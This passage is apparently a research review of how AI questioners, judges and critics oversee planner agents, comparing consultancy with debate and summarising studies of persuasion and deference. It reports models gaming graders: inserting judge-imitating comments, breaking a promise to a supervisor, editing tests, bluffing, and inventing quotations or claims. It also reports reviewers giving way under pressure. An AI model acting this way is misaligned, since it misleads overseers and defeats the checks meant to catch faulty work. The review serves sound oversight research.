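A model that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. In consultancy, D was about 56 percentage points for people but only 8 for the model, far below the 40 to 65 points in *LM vs LM*. In that paper, the examinee had no reason to defend its claim, and the examiner may already have known some of the answers.

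A questioner has less evidence it can trust than even these judges did, because nothing verifies a planner's description of its backups. For the judges, a program checked each quotation against the story, and the researchers told them to trust only quotations it had verified. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a tool, an expert arguing for a wrong answer could invent a different story.

Khan and colleagues also varied how hard the experts tried to persuade. Choosing the best of more candidate arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy, because consultants improved most when arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that models trained to be honest have more room to improve at defending falsehoods because they start out poor at it. The judge in these tests was a model that could ask questions, but its questions did not prevent the decline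 in accuracy. A planner that gets better at winning approval may also become harder to check by questioning.

### What the judges' questions added

The accuracies for consultancy include whatever the judges' questions were worth, but researchers have hardly measured how much that was.

Khan and colleagues directly tested the effect of letting judges ask questions, but only in debate. Human judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or just read a finished debate. This surprised the researchers, since a judge who asks questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Perhaps the opposing debater was already doing this, with the advantage of having read the story. If so, the result is weak evidence about consultancy, where nobody else raises objections. In the study's "static" consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a person then read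 the transcript and decided, so the study did not test consultancy without questions.

Kenton and colleagues came closer to removing the questions from consultancy when they cut both consultancy and debate from three rounds to one. They found no significant change in accuracy. With one round, the judge presumably has to decide before the consultant can answer any questions. The two extra rounds of questions and answers therefore seem to have done little to improve accuracy, at least for the model judges in that study.

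In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) also let a judge ask questions in a preliminary experiment with a Qwen model. They found no significant effect on accuracy and left questions out of their main experiments. They describe the finding as consistent with Khan and colleagues' result.

The mistakes human judges made suggest why questions might achieve so little. Khan and colleagues read every transcript in which a person chose the wrong answer. In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge failed to get the key quotations from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. The evidence was in the story and the consultant had read it, but the judge did not know what to ask for. In debate, the most common problem was that the debater arguing for the right answer made a weak case, usually by picking poor quotations.

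A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would compare three kinds of consultancy. In the first, the judge asks questions. In the second, the judge can only say "please continue", as in the encouragement control. In the third, the consultant writes the same number of words without interruption. The differences in D would show how much the questions help the judge against an expert who is trying to win.

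### Consultants who choose their own answer

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that forcing consultants to defend wrong answers half the time makes consultancy look bad. They tested judges on nine tasks, most without a hidden text, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The judges ranged from models much weaker than the experts to the same model as the experts. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But on tasks without a hidden text, judges did about as well answering alone as they did after a debate.

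The study also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. This is closer to a planner, which usually proposes what it thinks will work. The consultant chose the right answer for 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text-only questions without one, and 71% of those with images. Judges found it about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right.

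D was therefore close to zero, but a judge's accuracy would not show this. A judge that approved every answer to the text-only questions would be right 84% of the time without checking anything. A company that measures its questioner by how often approved plans succeed could likewise mistake the planner's skill for the questioner's.

In open debate, a second expert must argue against the first one's choice. Judges then noticed wrong choices much more often, although they also rejected right ones a little more often. Some of the difficulty in open consultancy may come from the questions, since those a strong model gets wrong are probably harder than average for a weak judge too.

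Questioning an expert can still be useful if the expert has no side to defend. In Bowman, Hyun and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered hard questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. So an expert that makes mistakes can still help its questioner, and the trouble in consultancy may come mainly from the expert defending a side.

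### People who start with the wrong belief

A judge who ends up with the right answer may have known it from the start. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore asked judges to answer both before and after hearing from the experts. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters.

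Five experiments involved 507 people. Eighty questioned a consultant for three rounds, and 92 read a debate of the same length. The rest read a debate and then answered a related question, or discussed the debate with other people or with AI models.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 people | 19 people |
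| Changed from right to wrong | 18 people | 4 people |
| Average confidence before, out of 100 | 57 | 58 |
| Average confidence after, out of 100 | 73 | 68 |

People who questioned a consultant became much more confident but no more accurate, which is the effect successful placation would have on a questioner. They also switched answers 42.5% of the time. If consultants argued for the true statement half the time, someone who always adopted the consultant's view would switch about half the time. Most of these people may have believed whatever they heard, although some of the switching could have been guesswork.

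One debate in the study shows what an opponent can contribute. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The debater for the true statement pointed out that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. A person questioning only a consultant who defended the false statement would have had to think of Concorde without help.

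The improvement from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 57.6% is still a poor score when guessing gives 50%. A group of 92 people who guessed would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. A rough calculation suggests that chance would produce a difference this large between the two groups' changes only about 3% of the time. Debate therefore probably did help more than consultancy, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

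The debates may also have been easier to judge than a planner's reports. The researchers required every debater to stay consistent with a broad claim behind its statement. The debater for the exploratory research therefore had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, a claim that is easy to refute. A planner with a faulty backup needs to defend only a small, plausible mistake.

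Combining several judges' answers raised accuracy further. Carro and colleagues retrospectively put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

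### Model judges who defer to the consultant

A company is more likely to use a model than a person as its questioner. Carro and colleagues tested consultancy with only one model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which was much more accurate than people at the start. They also told it to adopt either the true or the false broad claim about each topic, to see how it would handle mistaken beliefs. The table shows the judge's accuracy before and after hearing from the experts.

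| What the researchers told the judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| The true broad claim | 92.0% → 75.0% | 91.4% → 93.4% |
| The false broad claim | 11.0% → 21.0% | 13.1% → 8.1% |

In all three rows, consultancy moved accuracy towards 50%, as one would expect if the judge sometimes gave up its own answer and took the consultant's. If it does so in a share q of cases, its accuracy changes from a to

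(1 − q)a + q/2.

The table is consistent with a q of about 23% to 40%. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 deferred less than people did, but it also had more accuracy to lose by deferring. When the researchers told it nothing, its final accuracy in consultancy corresponded to a D of about 53 points. If it had ignored the consultant and kept its first answers, its D would have been about 69 points.

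Debate instead pushed the judge further towards whichever belief it had taken on, although these changes were small enough to be due to chance. They may also partly reflect confusing instructions, since the researchers told the judge to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough.

Other model judges, which saw only debates, gave mixed results. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, three other models from large companies changed little, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models had probably already learned most of the facts, so a debate could add little. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far below them. They did not vary this gap directly, and human judges differ from model judges in ways other than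 ability.

### A critic that knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when an opponent helps a model that acts as a judge. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution and a critic may agree or disagree with it, so neither model has to defend a position it assesses as wrong. The judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution with no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the benchmark ARC-AGI-2.

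The judges were scored by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for "correct" verdicts with the F1 for "incorrect" ones, which penalises a judge that approves everything. If 75% of the solutions are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of about 43%, because it never catches a wrong solution.

The table also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution itself, based on a review of the transcripts.

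| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
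| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. The two conditions held or failed together in every pair, so the experiment cannot show which matters more or whether both are necessary.

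A judge's ability to solve the problems does not explain the split. Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, but it gained 14 points from debate. Checking a proposed rule against an example can be much easier than discovering the rule. This is encouraging for a weak questioner, but all these judges could see the problem and the proposed solution, which is an important difference. Elasky and colleagues, who rewrote *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) in June after adding mathematics problems, conclude instead that the judge has to be above a certain level of capability. With so few pairs, it is hard to choose between the two explanations.

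Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs that improved, judges who saw only that message reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In another setup, two consultants independently solved the programming problems and defended their own answers, but no one was assigned to check the solutions. The larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly in this setup, and the smaller one got worse.

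A better judge can replace much of what a critic adds. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, macro-F1 on the programming problems was 69% in consultancy, which has no critic, and 83% in debate. With the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the scores were 81% and 84%. Simplifying the smaller judge's instructions also halved the advantage of debate, to 7.3 points. So a company whose questioner performs badly might first try a stronger model or a plainer prompt.

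Before adding a critic, the company could test the critic and the questioner on the same old plans, whose outcomes the company knows, and compare how well each identifies the plans that failed. If the critic does no better than the questioner, Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the critic's objections will not help.

### Training against a judge

These experiments used models that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. A planner trained on a questioner's approvals has many chances to discover what the questioner wrongly accepts. Exploiting such errors is called reward hacking, and the original debate proposal was meant partly to prevent it.

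Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), using the hidden-story design. In 2026, two teams trained models to solve mathematics problems under a weaker judge, with a critic arguing that each solution was wrong.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played the critic, whose reward was the share of verdicts against the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

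The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its solutions got worse. It adopted an authoritative tone, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. This judge asked no questions, so the result doesn't show whether questions would have slowed the decline.

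With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. The steadier accuracy matters more in practice, because a company without an answer key cannot tell when its model has peaked and training should stop.

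But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also kept it from fully explaining subtle mistakes. They had told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these critics got no reward for agreeing and eventually almost never did. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning, the critic began to bluff and invent quotations. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge, although the solver used capital letters and accusations.

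According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result with an easier set of problems. Their model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the model had little left to learn about the problems, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning.

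It is also unclear whether the critic has to learn along with the solver. Kenton and colleagues found that critics kept fixed during training were no better than no critic, and concluded that training both the critic and the solver is essential. They also cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) that used repeated sampling instead of training. In that experiment, a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

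### What a second informed party adds

A judge who asks questions can learn only about what the judge thinks to ask, and the party that wants approval chooses the replies. An informed opponent can volunteer a fact that the judge did not know existed, such as Concorde's first commercial flights or a damaging line in a story. The opponent also benefits from exposing problems with an answer that a consultant would benefit from hiding.

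In the backup example, a company could give a second model read-only access to the storage bucket. The questioner asks the planner how it knows that the backup works, and the planner describes the nightly schedule. The second model replies that the bucket is empty and supplies the file listing, which would expose an honest mistake as well as a lie.

The questioner would still have to decide whether to believe the planner or the critic, and either could make up a list of files. Khan and colleagues solved this problem with a program that verified quotations. A company could likewise have a program fetch the list directly from the storage system and mark it as genuine. Without that, the questioner would have only two unsupported accounts to judge. The planner could falsely claim that a restore had succeeded, and a critic rewarded for blocking plans could just as easily claim that a storage bucket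 was empty when it wasn't.

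## When the reviewer gives way

An explanation can win approval even from a reviewer that can check the answer itself. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that take images as well as text. Each model saw an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The models judged the same answers with and without a supporting explanation.

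| | No explanation | Plain explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| D (first row minus second) | 19.1 points | 17.1 points |
| Approved answers that are right, if half of all answers are right | 57.1% | 55.4% |

The first two rows are averages over the 14 judges, and the other two follow from them. If R₁ is the share of wrong answers rejected and R₂ the share of right answers rejected, then at even odds

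P(right | approved) = (1 − R₂) / [(1 − R₂) + (1 − R₁)].

Without an explanation, this is 76.7 / (76.7 + 57.6), or 57.1%. A judge that approved everything would score 50%, so these judges scored about seven points above that baseline before they read an explanation and about five points above it afterwards.

The explanations made judges reject fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two possible causes. Imagine that a judge rates how right each answer looks and accepts every answer above a certain bar. An explanation could lower the bar, or it could make wrong answers look more like right ones. The theory measures the two with

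c = ½[z(R₁) + z(R₂)] and d′ = z(R₁) − z(R₂),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The height of the bar is c, and d′ is how far apart right and wrong answers look to the judge. With plain explanations, c fell by 0.39 on average, while d′ showed no clear change. The judges lowered their standard but were about as discerning as before.

Cai and colleagues call this plausibility capture. In the strict sense, capture means that approval no longer depends on quality at all. These judges did not reach that point, but their approval depended only weakly on quality to begin with.

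A lower standard isn't always worse. Suppose a company gives such a judge 1,000 plans, of which 100 are faulty. At these rates, the judge would pass about 58 faulty plans and hold up 210 sound ones without explanations. With explanations, it would pass about 70 faulty plans and hold up 113 sound ones. The company would avoid about eight needless delays for each extra faulty plan that got through. That might be worthwhile for plans that are easy to undo, but probably not for one that ends by deleting a database.

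An explanation had to fit the answer to sway the judges. Generic text made them slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made all 14 judges much stricter. Deliberately persuasive arguments worked no better on average than plain explanations. So a placating reply only has to be coherent and relevant, as most of a capable planner's replies are. The judges even accepted more than a third of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" when a plausible explanation was added, compared with a tenth when the added text was generic.

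Two judges rejected more wrong answers when given plain explanations: Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna from 28.1% to 38.5%. Luna's result may not be general, because its rejection rate fell on a separate set of images. The rate for the eight open-weight models fell by about 20 points on average, which matters to a company that wants a small, cheap questioner.

All the tasks were visual, and models may trust text more when they would otherwise have to read a scan than when they would have to check a plan. But these judges could see the evidence. When Cai and colleagues gave 11 of them blank images instead, d′ fell in 40 of 44 comparisons. A questioner always works without the evidence, as those 11 judges did in that test. Knowing the subject helped only partly. On easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive explanations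 lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

Apparent evidence can make a reviewer even less likely to reject a wrong answer. On the separate set, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with one, and 50.3% when there was also a red box around the object that the answer named. The box correctly marked the object, but the object was the wrong answer to the question. A planner could mislead a reviewer in the same way, in good faith, by quoting a real log line that shows last night's backup job started when the question is whether it finished.

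### Conceding a point in conversation

Cai and colleagues' judges gave one verdict on each answer. At an approval gate, the questioner instead raises a doubt, reads the planner's reply, and decides in the same conversation.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared how models treat an opposing argument in conversation and outside it. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and kept the cases where another model chose a different answer. In one condition, the first model received the other model's answer and reasoning as a user's reply. In another, it saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. About half of the first model's original answers were right.

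| How the opposing answer arrived | Switched from a right answer | Switched from a wrong answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own | 31.1% | 55.7% | 24.6 |
| As a reply with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 21.1 |
| As a reply with no reasoning, formally worded | 16.4% | 31.7% | 15.2 |
| As a reply such as "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 17.1 |

These are averages over the eight models, and the last column uses unrounded figures. Overall, models switched 56.1% of the time when the full argument came as a reply and 43.6% when they saw it side by side with their own. As with the explanations in Cai and colleagues' study, most of the change was in how readily models gave way. The last column, which resembles D, fell by only 3.5 points. GPT-4o mini, however, switched more often in the side-by-side condition.

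In the bottom row, a bare assertion did better than a full argument. Kim and Khashabi attribute this to its casual, assertive tone. But their formal prompts also included an instruction for the model to consider its own earlier analysis, which "The answer should be C" lacked. That instruction may explain part of the difference.

Some AI referees of scientific papers show the same weakness in a setting closer to an approval gate. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), a model criticised papers and then received a confident rebuttal with no new evidence. It raised the scores of 81% of the papers and lowered none, and the average score rose by 0.53 points. Rejected papers gained about as much as the best accepted ones. *ReviewerToo* (2025) also found that AI reviewers performed worse after rebuttals. Human reviewers seem harder to sway without evidence. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and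 Rebuttal Process* (2025), a study of a large machine-learning conference, found that rebuttals that backed their clarifications with evidence were more likely to raise scores than vague defences. However, a paper's first scores and the other reviewers' scores were also strong predictors of score changes.

This suggests that the questioner should not decide whether to approve the plan during the dialogue. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to present the disagreement as an evaluation in a new session. A company could give the plan, the questions and the replies to a fresh copy of the questioner. This would probably help only modestly, because even when models saw both positions side by side, they abandoned almost a third of their right answers. The fresh copy would also have no new evidence.

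The models Kim and Khashabi tested are old by now, and newer ones may be harder to sway. In a more recent benchmark of 22 models, advanced ones repeated an authoritative false claim on at most 11% of questions, while an older model did so on 80%.

### Auditors that held firm

The best evidence that current models can resist pressure is a benchmark result in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026). Nine models each played the assistant to an auditor reviewing a manufacturer's accounts. In one case, the manufacturer had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, but the audit team had expected $1.95 million. Management said the gap existed because two customers, who each accounted for $550,000 of it, had signed payment plans. The documents confirmed only one plan, so the evidence supported setting aside $1.4 million.

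The models had no instructions on how to treat an explanation without documents. They still reached the supported figure in 371 of 432 first estimates and accepted management's whole explanation in only 36. Those 36 acceptances are the closest thing in the experiment to placation, since the second payment plan was plausible but nobody had shown that it existed.

Each first estimate then received 15 different follow-up messages in separate trials, 6,480 in all. In most trials, the engagement partner (who leads the audit), a fellow auditor or the client's chief financial officer called the estimate too high or too low without giving evidence. Wang analysed the trials that followed a supported first estimate. No model yielded significantly when the financial officer wanted a lower figure, which would have raised the client's reported profit, and only 2 of 371 estimates fell.

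People inside the firm had more influence. When the partner called the estimate too high, two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, lowered it in 38 of 38 and 43 of 48 trials respectively. The six commercial models hardly ever lowered their estimates, but they raised them in 25% of trials when the partner wanted a higher figure, compared with 4% when a neutral message asked them to confirm or revise. A planner that works for the same company as its questioner may be more like a fellow auditor than a client, and Qwen3.8 27B lowered its estimate for the fellow auditor in about a third of trials.

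Wang also had the partner or the financial officer hint at a promotion or a job for the human auditor. The models then gave way less often, and most of them referred the matter to someone more senior. When the hint came from the client, they referred it upward in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the extra sentence was about an office move.

These results are encouraging, but the pressure was mild. The financial officer offered no reasons, whereas the explanations in Cai and colleagues' study gave many. The models also had the case file with documents that settled each item. And auditing has an explicit rule for this situation, which the models had probably learned.

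In auditing, inquiry alone does not provide sufficient evidence, a rule that the PCAOB's AS 1105 also applies to controls. Wang cites two other standards for it, the international ISA 500 and the American AS 2305. An auditor first estimates what an account should contain and compares the estimate with what the client recorded. If the difference is significant, the auditor asks management about it and must corroborate the reply with other evidence. Without corroboration, the auditor does not change the estimate.

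Under this rule, a question-only agent's approval could never be enough evidence that a plan is sound, however good its questions are, because it only asks questions. It could still find reasons to reject a plan, because an inadequate or contradictory answer counts against the plan even without corroboration.

### A salesperson's word

Wang mentions another study, *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026), in which an agent accepted a sales representative's claims in nearly every case where the company's records contradicted them. The study used 100 simulated sales calls from a benchmark of business tasks, and the agent had to decide whether each customer was worth pursuing. In one call, the representative tells the customer that an order fits the budget and that installation will take a day. The company's price list puts the order $1,400 over budget, and its policy allows three days for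 installation.

In 31 cases, the representative called a budget or timeline acceptable when the records showed otherwise. A model that read the call approved the deal in 29 of them. Seven models from four developers, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Fable 5.1, were misled in 87% to 97% of the cases.

The models saw only the transcript of the call, although Wang's summary could suggest that they weighed the records against the representative's word and chose to believe the representative. They had no price list or installation policy, so they could not have known that the representative's claims were false. Their mistake was to treat an interested party's claims as settled when they had no means of checking them.

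Balakavi's models had only the transcript, as a questioner does, which makes the study more relevant to questioners. It also helps explain why those models gave way and Wang's, which had documents to compare with the explanation, didn't. But most of Wang's models were also newer, and they were playing members of a profession with a strict rule about evidence. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

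Balakavi doesn't claim to have shown that the representative's assurances caused the mistakes. That would require comparing the same calls with and without them, and the representative gave assurances in all but 3 of the 35 deals that failed. Balakavi also didn't test whether the models would have been more careful if the prompt had pointed out that sales representatives want to close deals.

### Planners that learn what their grader wants

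An agent can satisfy a reviewer more easily if it has learned what the reviewer rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training teaches models to aim for what their grader, the automated process that scores their work, rewards. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that taught it to solve problems but included no safety training.

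A model that optimizes for its grader's approval usually behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped these preferences.

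Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, if it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Before it read any of the documents, it already broke the promise about as often as the 87% in the table. Learning that the grader valued honesty changed its behaviour, even though it had also learned that the leadership preferred a finished task.

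A planner that treats its questioner as a grader might run trial restores if the questioner rewards evidence of them, but it would write "standard backup procedure" if the questioner rewarded those words. People also adjust to an audience whose views they know, but a model can do it over thousands of training tasks.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. This time the documents described preferences about coding style. The grader's preference shifted the behaviour of the ordinary gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the ordinary version and 15 in the cheating one. So the tendency varies widely between models.

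The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run of an older model, mostly on short programming tasks. None of the tests had a questioner or an approval gate. A planner might respond differently to a questioner it encounters only in deployment than to the grader used in its training.

A planner trained directly on its questioner's approval would have a stronger incentive to say whatever wins approval. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded small Qwen models only for how far they changed a listener's beliefs. The models became much more persuasive, and with a stubborn listener, the number of claims they made up rose from about one per game to more than six. They also used false information more consistently when trained against a stubborn listener than against a neutral one. If a questioner cannot check what it hears, making it harder to convince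 could therefore lead the planner to invent better evidence.

### Questioners that stop questioning

A reviewer can also fail by drifting out of its role. The nearest parallel to a questioner is a Socratic tutor, a model that knows the solution to a student's problem but may only use questions to guide the student to it. In *Mitigating Scaffolding Collapse in Socratic Tutors via Representation Alignment*, Shao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had another model play a student who tries to make the tutor give up. They counted a dialogue as a collapse if, within 16 turns, the tutor revealed the answer, explained too much, stopped asking questions, ignored a misconception or left its role in some other way.

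The tutor was Qwen3-8B, instructed to stay Socratic. When the student kept asking directly for the answer to a mathematics problem, the tutor gave way in 68% of dialogues, after about eight turns on average. When the student falsely claimed to have understood, it gave way in only 36% of dialogues, but sooner, after about four turns on average. The second tactic is closer to placation, since the student wants the tutor to accept the claim and move on.

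A planner usually wants approval, not answers, and a questioner may have no solution to reveal, but it can reveal what the planner needs to say to get approval. If the planner asks what it would take to get the migration approved, and the questioner replies that it needs to hear about a successful trial restore, the planner knows what to write. Shao and colleagues also used small models and students designed to break them, so their rates are weak evidence about a large model with an ordinary planner.

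Agents can slip out of their role even when nobody pressures them to. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) covers conversations in which one agent bought something for a customer and another sold it. The agents sometimes began to speak and act for the other side, as when a customer's agent started to offer hotel packages. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting, and mostly from about the seventh turn on. The customer's agent switched sides more often than the seller's. It is also the one that resembles a questioner, since it has to judge an offer from a party that wants it accepted.

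The researchers counted only the 93% of conversations that ended in a deal. A company that checked only whether its agent had booked a room would have noticed nothing wrong. Similarly, a questioner that has begun to argue for the plan will still approve it, so the company has to read the dialogue or test the questioner with faulty plans to detect the change.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that had authority over others' work and found that they often deferred to it anyway. The researchers modelled three senior roles on real institutions and altered the material each role received.

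The first task was to decide whether a conference should accept a paper. The agents could read the full paper, the authors' rebuttal and four reviews. Three vague reviews argued against the real conference's decision, and one detailed review argued for it. The agents sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Some of that may have been honest disagreement with the conference, since agents that saw only the paper disagreed with its decision often enough to account for all but 17 of the 48 percentage points.

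For each of these decisions, one agent wrote a recommendation, and a second read the same material and made the final decision. The second agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. Adding another approver above a questioner may therefore achieve very little if the approver reads the questioner's verdict. Some of the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment likewise just summarised what a critic had told them.

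In the second role, the agent was a judge ruling on a legal case after the researchers planted a false statement in one lawyer's argument. The case record showed that the statement was false, and only 2.9% of rulings repeated it as fact. As in Wang's experiment, models did well when they had a document that settled the question.

The third role was to write a parliamentary report from witnesses' evidence. The researchers attached two limitations to certain claims, for example that a study was small or its results provisional. Agents citing these claims left out both limitations in 20% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. A planner that relies on other agents' reports could unintentionally mislead its questioner in the same way. For example, a tester might report that it restored one table out of forty, and the planner might then tell the questioner "we tested the restore".

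### Safeguards that failed and safeguards that helped

The simplest safeguard is to tell the reviewer to be careful. Cai and colleagues tried five such instructions on ten judges who had read persuasive explanations. Telling judges to decide conservatively worked best, raising the rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter. Telling them to answer the question themselves first raised it by about an eighth. The results varied widely between judges. The conservative instruction improved Gemma 3-12B by 22.7 percentage points but made InternVL3.5-8B slightly worse. A questioner would find it hard to work out its own answer first, because it doesn't have the evidence.

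Xie and colleagues had more success with a short list of the senior agent's duties, such as deciding independently and overriding recommendations that merely count votes. The agents then followed the vague majority in 28% of cases instead of 48%. They also followed a detailed majority that agreed with the real decision slightly less often, in 91% of cases instead of 99%. The gap between the two rates widened from 51 to 63 points, so the list made the agents better at distinguishing between the two kinds of majority, not just less willing to follow any majority.

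Shao and colleagues compared several safeguards meant to stop the tutors from giving the answer to a student who kept demanding it. The table gives the range over five school and university subjects, including mathematics and biology.

| Safeguard | Dialogues that collapsed | Dialogues with excessive refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to stay Socratic | 60–71% | 6–8% |
| Examples of good dialogues | 43–52% | 5–7% |
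| A filter that has bad replies rewritten | 38–48% | 9–11% |
| PedagogicalRL, an earlier training method | 31–42% | 3–4% |
| Shao and colleagues' training method | 24–32% | 2–3% |

Their method trains the tutor to prefer good questions to collapsed replies, giving more weight to collapses early in a dialogue. It also tries to keep the model's internal states for the two kinds of reply distinct. The researchers had noticed that these states started to drift before the tutor's words did. A company with access to a model's internals might use this drift as a warning, but it could be only a side effect of whatever causes the collapse. Even with the best method, about three in ten mathematics dialogues collapsed. The filter's result suggests that screening each message may not work well as a way to enforce the ban on statements.

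More reasoning didn't help in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments. Reasoning models lost their role in 32.7% of conversations at low effort and 32.9% at high effort. Prompts that spelled out whose side the agent was on reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Requiring a structured response at certain points worked best, lowering the rate to 9%. A questioner could use a form listing the open questions and the evidence received for each, though nobody has tested this at an approval gate.

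Another option is to let the reviewer do something other than approve or reject, such as refer the matter to a senior person. Most of Wang's models did this when the client hinted at a job, but they seldom did so without such a hint. Referral therefore seems to protect more against obvious impropriety than against a plausible answer.

Giving the reviewer the missing evidence backfired at first in Balakavi's study. When GPT-4o mini received the price list and the installation policy along with the call, it found more of the real problems but raised so many false ones that the share of calls it assessed exactly right fell from 41% to 18%. A more cautious prompt lowered the share to 11%. Newer models handle records better. Claude Sonnet 5 got 76% right when it had the price list and answered a separate question about each requirement.

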